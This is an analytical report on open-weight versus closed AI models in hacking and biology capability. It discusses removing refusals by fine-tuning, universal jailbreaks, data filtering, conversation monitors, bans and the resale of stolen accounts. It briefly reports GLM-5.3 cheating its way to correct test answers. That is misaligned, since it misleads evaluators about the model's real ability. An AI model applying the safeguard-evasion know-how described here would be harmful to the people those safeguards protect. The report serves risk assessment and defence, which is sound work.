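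The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, tested GLM-5.2 on general ability and hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released just over four months earlier. The hacking result agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks.

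CAISI combined its tests with a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability $\theta_i$, each task *j* has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then looks for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. For the general scale, those results came from 35 models and 15 tests. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it 91% of the time. The method can compare models that took different tests, but it reduces each model to one number, which can mislead when a model is good at some things and poor at others.

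The individual scores show how uneven GLM-5.2 is:

| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software, public test (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language, private test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
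| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it no longer distinguishes them. The gap is widest on the private software test and on exploits, which are code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on the private software test. Z.ai had rated the model's coding higher, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would imply a lag of two months at most.

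### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found that the model beat GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities but was far behind the leading US models.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a full attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models scored 76.2% on average, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from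 Claude's answers, which contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

The two institutes did not express any of this in months, which would have been hard because the lag depends on the measure. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 first completed it about three months later, but in only one of its ten runs. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven runs out of ten, a success rate Kimi K3 had not matched.

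Reliability matters less when an attacker can try again. If each run has a 10% chance of success, 22 runs give about a 90% chance of at least one success. On a defended network, though, the failed runs might alert someone. An estimate based on one success in ten runs is also very rough, since the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

Evaluations from October and November 2026 gave different results. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks. The index draws mostly on tests of building exploits, the skill in which GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were furthest behind.

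GLM-5.3 could nevertheless do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which the model turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A model half a year behind the frontier was therefore good enough to attack people after a fix had been written but before it reached their computers.

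Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, saw progress on multi-step attacks from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though less reliable, and found that it solved none of the challenges in a suite of multi-step attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed some multi-step attacks in Irregular's tests. Pogorelec also reports that some of GLM-5.3's correct answers came from cheating, so a raw score could overstate its skill.

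Vals, another testing company, found the smallest gap. According to The Geek's Russian-language news item *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, DeepSeek's model averaged 73% on two simulated corporate networks, while Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, averaged 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A gap of eight percentage points doesn't necessarily mean a short lag, and estimating the lag would require knowing when a closed model first scored 73%.

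### Why the estimates differ

The disagreement is clear for GLM-5.2, which several groups tested. They matched it to different closed models, and the lags between those models' release dates and GLM-5.2's differ by up to a factor of two.

| Source | Test | Closest closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index from Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months |
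| CAISI | Hacking tests combined | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | All tests combined | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they cover different fields. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3 seems to have been further behind in hacking, since The Decoder contrasts its strong general scores with its weak results on exploits. An analyst therefore can't estimate the lag in hacking by applying a standard correction to the general lag.

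The choice of test within a field can matter just as much. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on CAISI's public software test and by 36 on its private one. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the test questions can end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models* compared separate sets of public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from poor hosting, which makes a model perform worse, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

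The estimates also use different closed models as the frontier. Epoch's general index leaves out models with too few public results, and Epoch warns that companies sometimes withhold their best models, which would make the true lag longer. CAISI included Mythos Preview and tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so its comparison measures what the models can do. A member of the public would have got less help with hacking from the closed models.

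Finally, evaluators differ in how hard they try to bring out a model's full ability, a process researchers call capability elicitation. They can give a model better instructions or tools, more attempts or more tokens. Z.ai supplied a special prompt for mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's evaluation in early July and 24.4% in the joint evaluation later that month, a difference more than three times the margin of error CAISI reported.

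A larger token budget can make more difference than the entire lag between open and closed models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes work by Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long a human would need for the hacking tasks they can complete. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models also trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. At that rate, the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress. An actor who gives a downloaded model more tokens might get further with it than a standard test of a newer closed model would suggest, though extra tokens would usually improve the closed model too. To check whether the token budget affected its comparison, AISI raised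 its limit to 50 million tokens per task and used all 96 tasks. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

### Biology

There seems to be no measurement for biology comparable to those for hacking. The nearest is an assessment by SaferAI, a non-profit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. Those two models came out in April 2026, about two months before GLM-5.2. If the finding means that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from a few months before April, the lag is about two months longer than the reported few months. The ​summary gives one description for both fields, so the lag in biology alone could be shorter or longer.

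CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and graded whether it answered and in how much detail, but did not check the answers for accuracy. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8 on the graduate science test, which includes biology. This is weak evidence of parity, because both models scored above 90% and answering multiple-choice questions is a different skill from helping somebody through a failed laboratory procedure.

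AISI has measured that skill in closed models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they overtook biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions in early 2024 and began to write workable laboratory protocols late that year. The report cites outside data putting the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If biology followed the general pattern, open models would have reached both levels by the late summer of 2025. This inference is uncertain because a model can be close to the frontier in general and far behind in one specialised skill, as with Kimi K3. AISI already has expert baselines for its biology questions, so publishing open-weight models' scores against them would show directly which levels those models have passed.

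## Safeguards on downloaded models

An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier may have been trained to refuse to help with an attack, but whether it keeps refusing depends on the person who downloaded it.

### Safeguards that need the user's cooperation

A developer's filters, monitoring and bans do not come with the weights, so a downloaded copy has a filter only if its owner adds one. Mistral, a French AI company, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The Next Web describes it as part of an industry effort to add guardrails outside the model itself. A school that hosts a downloaded chatbot can add such a filter, but a malicious actor can leave it out.

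Fine-tuning can undo the trained refusals that come with the weights, because a model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If refusals are such a wrapper, further fine-tuning can remove them.

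Once one person removes a downloaded model's refusals and uploads the altered copy, most malicious actors only have to find that copy and run it. Suppose ten of 1,000 malicious actors know how to remove the refusals. If one of them uploads an altered copy, the other 990 can use it without learning how to make their own. The person who uploads it may not even be malicious.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

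OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually assessed the dangers of such models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this overlooks determined attackers, who would alter the model first. In this study for OpenAI, they examined how capable gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker fine-tuned it to cause harm.

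The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers acted as this attacker, using the company's most effective training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none, and its score on a graduate-level science test did not fall.

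They then tried to make the model better at biology by training it to answer specialist questions and use a web browser. For comparison, they used o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, in a version that did not refuse requests. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| What the biology test covered | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
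|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Significantly better |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, while the altered version outscored human experts. A low score on that test therefore gave almost no information about the model's knowledge. The altered model stayed below the expert standard at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

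SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a web browser. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the study understates what an attacker could have got from them and therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

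For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. Its score on separate, professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five small simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches.

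Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group using its own computers to search public code for flaws, but hardly for a group trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold called "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or hacking. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was assessing its own product, although it could have chosen a much easier test.

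The study could not rule out that a better-prepared attacker would get further. The tools were simple, the training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The researchers also did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which might have helped. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in an attack.

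Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing open-weight models. If ten releases in a row each beat the best existing model by two points, each one looks like a marginal change, but together they raise the best score by 20 points.

The gpt-oss scores are now out of date. Less than a year after gpt-oss failed on every small network, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten runs. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, which took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk can't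 be extended to models like these.

### Models that rarely refuse

SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in dual-use biology, meaning biology with both legitimate and harmful applications. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them, so an attacker could use it for similar tasks without first modifying it to remove refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

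CAISI's results were less extreme. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits but blocked some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than the American models' safeguards did. The two evaluations' results probably differ because they used different questions. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that anyone who hosts the model can bypass its safeguards.

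A low refusal rate can also help defenders, and GLM-5.2 was among the models that Hugging Face used against OpenAI's agents.

Z.ai told Axios that it would spend part of the two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights strengthening the model's safety and security controls. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

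Anthropic's team also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 and found, according to Kumari, that it refused less and could still do most of its normal work. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, is more doubtful about alteration in general. It says that removing refusals from the largest models has uncertain results and often makes them perform worse. Both could be right, because staff at a leading AI company may be better at removing refusals than an anonymous hobbyist. An analyst who wants to know whether an actor has access above some capability threshold should therefore test the altered copy the actor would use, since the original's scores may overstate what that copy can do.

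CTC Sentinel also reports that some answers open with a refusal and then supply everything the user asked for. An evaluator who read only the opening would count them as safe.

### What counts of altered models can show

Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reported in April that model-sharing platforms held thousands of models altered to stop refusing requests, with millions of downloads in total. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells AI security, and so has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The following month, public radio station WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) said that removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but had recently become far more accessible and popular.

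These figures can overstate the number of people who use altered models, because one enthusiast may download a dozen versions to compare them, and an automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts. They can also understate it, because a single download can serve thousands of people if the downloader hosts the model on a website.

Download counts are an even weaker guide to how many users are malicious. People also want a model that never refuses because they write violent fiction, test security systems, study AI safety or are tired of refusals to harmless questions. Suppose five million downloads represent 500,000 people. If one in 1,000 of them intends serious harm, 500 users are malicious, but if one in 100,000 does, only five are. Estimating the share of malicious actors with access would also require knowing how many have no such model.

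The counts also combine models of very different ability. Many altered models come in versions compressed to run on a home computer, and each of these counts as much as an altered model close to the frontier. An unaltered copy of GLM-5.2 isn't counted, even though it refused none of SaferAI's tasks.

The figures show that altered copies are plentiful and easy to find, so the refusals built into a popular open-weight model are not much of an obstacle to anyone who can run it.

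### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Removing a model's refusals cannot reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. A first filter looked for terms common in hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training documents. In a less strict version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

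The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on subjects such as dual-use virology. The filtered models scored poorly on it but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of related text, in 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected only by safety training after pretraining.

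The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the text the models originally learned from, so an attacker with a larger collection might restore more. The models were also small and fairly weak. The researchers trained them only until they scored 50% on the biology test, on which guessing would score 25%. Nobody knows whether the result would hold for a model near the frontier.

A more immediate problem is that filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone gives them. An actor can supply much of what the filter removed by connecting the model to a search engine or giving it the right papers. The actor has to know roughly what to look for, so filtering should hinder novices more than trained biologists.

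OpenAI's results with gpt-oss seem less encouraging. The company roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training the model. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and the two did about equally well on biology. But halving the material on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of it. Together, the studies suggest that filtering must be nearly complete to have much effect. More hopefully, Wallace and colleagues also inferred that attackers may gain little by restoring the removed data.

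### Making weights resist alteration

The other main countermeasure leaves the knowledge in the model but is meant to make it hard to recover. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal processing becomes incoherent when it handles harmful text. This is intended to leave no usable processing for later fine-tuning to build on.

O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers have so far consistently undone these methods with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, while the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps. One earlier method also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

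Circuit breaking was more useful as an addition to filtering, because it gave some protection when an attacker supplied the missing information directly. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the relevant documents. As with refusals, one successful attacker could publish the result for everyone else to use.

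### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialised facts, and the documents that contain them tend to use distinctive words, so a simple list of terms could clear more than 90% of the training documents without closer review. Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming and on knowing how computers and networks behave. A model trained without any of that material could not write software. Removing only the texts about security flaws would also remove material that teaches a model to repair them, and a model that understands code well could probably still find the flaws.

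OpenAI's results support this indirectly. Specialist training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, which suggests that a lack of specialist knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. The model mostly needed to get better at planning and using tools, skills that every developer is trying to improve for ordinary customers. Neither study trained a model on data with hacking material filtered out, so nobody has tested the point directly.

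Feedback also comes much faster in hacking than in biology. A model can run attack code and, if it fails, try again within seconds, which lets it make up for gaps in what it learned. In biology, someone has to carry out the experiment in a laboratory, and the result may take days.

Filtering has a drawback in biology too, because a model that knows little virology is less useful to people developing vaccines. But it lets developers publish a model with less of the dangerous knowledge. For hacking, the main decision left is whether to publish the weights at all. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital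 needs longer to change its defenses.

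## Jailbreaks and illicit accounts on closed models

Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals in private and take as long as they like. On a closed model, a malicious actor has to obtain an account, get useful help past the safeguards and keep the account until the work is finished, and the company can step in at any point. The share of a group that manages all this is

$$a_{\text{closed}} = p_{\text{account}} \times p_{\text{help}} \times p_{\text{keep}}$$

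where each fraction counts only the people who got through the previous step. Suppose 90% of a group can obtain an account, 20% of those can get the help they want, and half of those finish before the company bans them. Then 9% of the group has effective access. Most published tests concern the middle step, and they measure it in ways that are hard to convert into a share of people.

### What "every model can be jailbroken" means

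At the end of 2025, AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so someone with one can keep asking questions throughout a long project. "Every model can be jailbroken" is a fair summary of that result, but it doesn't show what share of malicious actors can jailbreak one. If one team can break a model, the share is above zero, but it could be anywhere from one in a million to nearly all.

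AISI's testers are specialists who work with the companies whose models they attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar jailbreak. But a novice may not need to develop one. An AISI expert broke one leading system in only 10 minutes because an attack that worked on it was already public. Almost anyone with an account who looks for a working public jailbreak can use it until the company blocks it.

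Malicious users don't always need a jailbreak. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests directly, and that protection could be uneven even within one subject.

### How often an attempt succeeds

Companies often report how many harmful requests a model refuses. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts therefore succeeded 8.5% of the time with Astra and 41% with Sol.

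If each attempt has an independent chance *s* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

Ten attempts would give an actor a 59% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 99.5% chance with Sol. To reach a 90% chance, the actor would need 26 attempts with Astra and five with Sol. A nearly fivefold reduction in the success rate per attempt would thus mean about twenty more attempts for a persistent actor.

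Real attempts aren't independent. A model that has refused a request will often refuse it again, so a person with only one idea may never succeed. Someone who finds a real weakness may succeed every time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a report from the New York Times, describes an extreme case in which AISI's red team sent thousands of automated prompts to an AI system that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The system eventually gave a full recipe, though the success rate per attempt was tiny. An ordinary customer who tried this would give the company thousands of chances to notice.

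OpenAI's percentages cover only refusals by the model, and separate filters could block some of the answers it does give. The percentages also come from OpenAI's own collection of attacks, and a model that does well on that collection can still be vulnerable to attacks outside it.

### Expert hours

AISI instead records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In the clearest comparison, it tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The older one took 10 minutes, while the newer one took more than seven hours and the tester had to develop a new attack. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, who leads AISI's red team, adds comparisons between subjects and between companies.

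| Comparison | Quickest | Slowest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older) | Over 7 hours (newer) | AISI |
| One model, different subjects | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | Davies |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |

After six months of progress, the newer system took about 40 times longer to jailbreak, but on a single model, the best-protected subject also took about 30 times longer than other subjects. Anyone quoting a single figure for jailbreak difficulty therefore has to specify the model and the subject. An actor who needs any model above a given capability threshold can choose the least protected one. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. If one of those systems is above the threshold,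 it could give most of a group of actors access, however well other developers protect their models.

AISI and Davies both attribute the improvement to investment, such as in filters that check conversations for biological misuse. Greater capability alone has not made models much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. A company could therefore release a much more capable model that is just as easy to jailbreak as its last one.

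More recent figures suggest that safeguards against hacking requests have improved, at least at some companies. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is far longer than Davies's 10 minutes for subjects other than biology. However, the models were different, and getting hacking tips may be easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

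Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, may have ended AISI's run of successful jailbreaks. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the model and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, without finding a universal jailbreak. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reports more than 1,000 hours of testing and adds that AISI made progress towards a jailbreak in its initial test period.

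Even the lower figure would be a large change. If experts found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every 330 hours, they would have about a 5% chance of going 1,000 hours without finding one. That suggests an average search longer than 330 hours, compared with seven hours for the better-protected system in AISI's earlier test. The real difference is probably smaller, because a thousand testers who each spend an hour are unlikely to get as far as one specialist who builds on earlier findings.

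Davies calls hours a rough measure. His team gets better at attacking as companies get better at defending, so a model that took seven hours to jailbreak in 2026 would probably be better defended than one that took seven hours in 2025. Automation also makes hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tool like that could sharply reduce the hours of human work while still requiring a lot of computing and producing a lot of suspicious traffic.

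### From hours to a share of people

Converting hours into a share requires knowing how many people give up. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, offers a rule: each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. If effort rises from $E_0$ to $E_1$, the fraction who continue is then

$$\frac{E_0}{E_1}$$

If a plot needs 100 hours of work and a jailbreak adds seven, 93% of attackers continue. If novices need 300 hours to find the same jailbreak, only 25% of them continue. If someone has already published it and using it takes 10 minutes, almost nobody gives up.

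The rule is crude, and 10 hours of repeated refusals may discourage people more than 10 hours of steady progress. But it shows why measuring a safeguard in expert hours can make it look weaker or stronger than it is. Seven hours is little time for an expert planning a long attack, but a task that takes an expert that long may be impossible for someone who has no idea how to begin.

Klempner uses the rule to defend the safeguards on closed models against the objection that attackers can simply download an open-weight one. Switching to an open-weight model and learning to run it also takes effort, and that model may be weakest on the hardest technical problems. This argument is weaker when an altered copy is easy to find and a website will run it for the user.

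### Whether the answer is any use

A jailbroken model can give an answer that sounds dangerous but is useless in practice. AISI found that answers obtained with its universal jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. An unprotected model can still be wrong about biology, and a jailbroken one will make much the same mistakes. AISI also warns that it measured success by whether the model complied, not by whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it.

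Alice, the AI security company where Klempner works, applied a stricter test in February 2026. Its staff posed as a lone attacker and asked several leading models about biological and explosive weapons in ordinary conversation, without technical jailbreaks. Specialists with doctorates reviewed the answers and counted a failure only when the material was both highly unsafe and practical enough to act on. One conversation ran to 54 pages and gave detailed help with dangerous biological material, from acquiring it to using it.

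Klempner presents examples, so the exercise shows that such failures happen but not how often. The specialists' judgement is still more informative than a count of refusals, but it can't establish whether someone without their training would have noticed the mistakes in an answer or managed the laboratory work.

### A benchmark for terrorism

Terrorists ask about much more than biology and hacking, and companies often give the other subjects less attention in their tests. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the first results of a benchmark for terrorist misuse. The organisation, which DW describes as an online watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, tested 23 open-weight and four closed models with almost 2,500 questions.

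The testers sent each question as a single message in English, without using a jailbreak or trying again after a refusal. The questions covered 26 of about 150 ways terrorists might misuse AI. The testers stated a harmful purpose, a harmless one or none at all. They judged whether an answer gave real help by comparing it with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

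Around a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what such a search would easily find. The models fully refused 57% of the questions, and in another 15% they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. They complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful aim and 42% when the user gave a harmless reason for the same technical request. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other weapons.

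The average of about 33% is the share of answers that were useful, not the share of terrorists who could get useful answers. It also mostly reflects open-weight models, since only four of the 27 models were closed. Two of the open-weight models were copies that somebody had altered to stop refusing, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving those two out would lower the average to about 28%, assuming that every model received the same number of questions and that all the altered copies' compliant answers were useful.

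An actor can do better than the average by asking several models and keeping the best answer. If five models each had an independent one-in-three chance of helping, at least one would help 87% of the time. Models tend to refuse similar things, so the true figure would be lower, but still above a third. In the pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the public could easily find.

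Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. That is fair in one respect, because real users can rephrase a question or try again. It is less clear that the benchmark as a whole gives a floor, because models could guard against the untested kinds of misuse better or worse than the 26 it covered. Helpful answers to single questions also may not be enough for a workable attack.

Whether a model was closed or open-weight did not fully determine its rank. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and the Chinese model MiniMax was close behind. Mistral's two models and the altered copies came last. But the test asked only one question per conversation, so it did not measure how much monitoring and bans protect closed models.

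### How quickly the company notices

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system that screens conversations with Fable 5 for hacking. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If a request is blocked, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, handles it instead on most of Anthropic's services.

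Anthropic ran these safeguards on 410 attempts at ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. That detection rate is high, but ExploitBench measures hacking skill and gives the model no reason to disguise its work, while a malicious user might try to disguise theirs.

Whether 27 turns is soon enough depends on the task. An actor who wants the model to carry out a long attack by itself loses the stronger model early, but one who wants a few pieces of advice may already have them by then.

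An actor who is caught can also still use the fallback model. In a test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts without safeguards, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A flagged user who falls back to Opus 4.8 therefore loses most of the ability to build such exploits, but the model may still be capable enough for easier attacks. Opus 4.8 has its own restrictions, and Anthropic directs people doing legitimate security work to a verification programme.

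The chance of finishing a project undetected falls quickly as the project gets longer. If the company catches a fraction *q* of harmful requests and bans the user each time, the chance of making *n* requests on one account is

$$p_{\text{keep}}=(1-q)^n$$

A user whose project takes 30 requests has a 74% chance of finishing without being caught if the company catches one request in 100, and a 4% chance if it catches one in ten. With unlimited new accounts, a user facing the higher detection rate would still be banned only about three times before finishing. Catching one request in ten would therefore stop most such projects if bans were permanent, but would only briefly delay them if a new account took five minutes to open.

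Companies also differ in what they do after a refusal. Klempner says some, including Anthropic, can close a conversation that reaches a dangerous subject, while others let the user continue. OpenAI combines refusals and filters with later analysis of conversations, so it can act against an account after the model has answered.

### False, stolen and resold accounts

A banned actor can open another account with a false identity, use someone else's account or pay a middleman who has one. Stolen accounts are especially hard for the company to detect because the payments and earlier conversations are genuine, so the victim may notice first, when the bill arrives.

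In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in a US federal court in Virginia over the theft and resale of access to its Azure OpenAI service. It alleged that a group had used stolen customer credentials to reach the service, bypassed the safeguards and sold the access to others, who used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and a court order let it seize a website the group relied on.

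The buyers wanted abusive images, which is very different from wanting a biological weapon, but a middleman could sell more dangerous help in the same way. Buyers don't need to know how to steal a credential or write a jailbreak, because the middleman supplies both. As a result, $p_{\text{account}}$ and $p_{\text{help}}$ rise together while the middleman stays in business.

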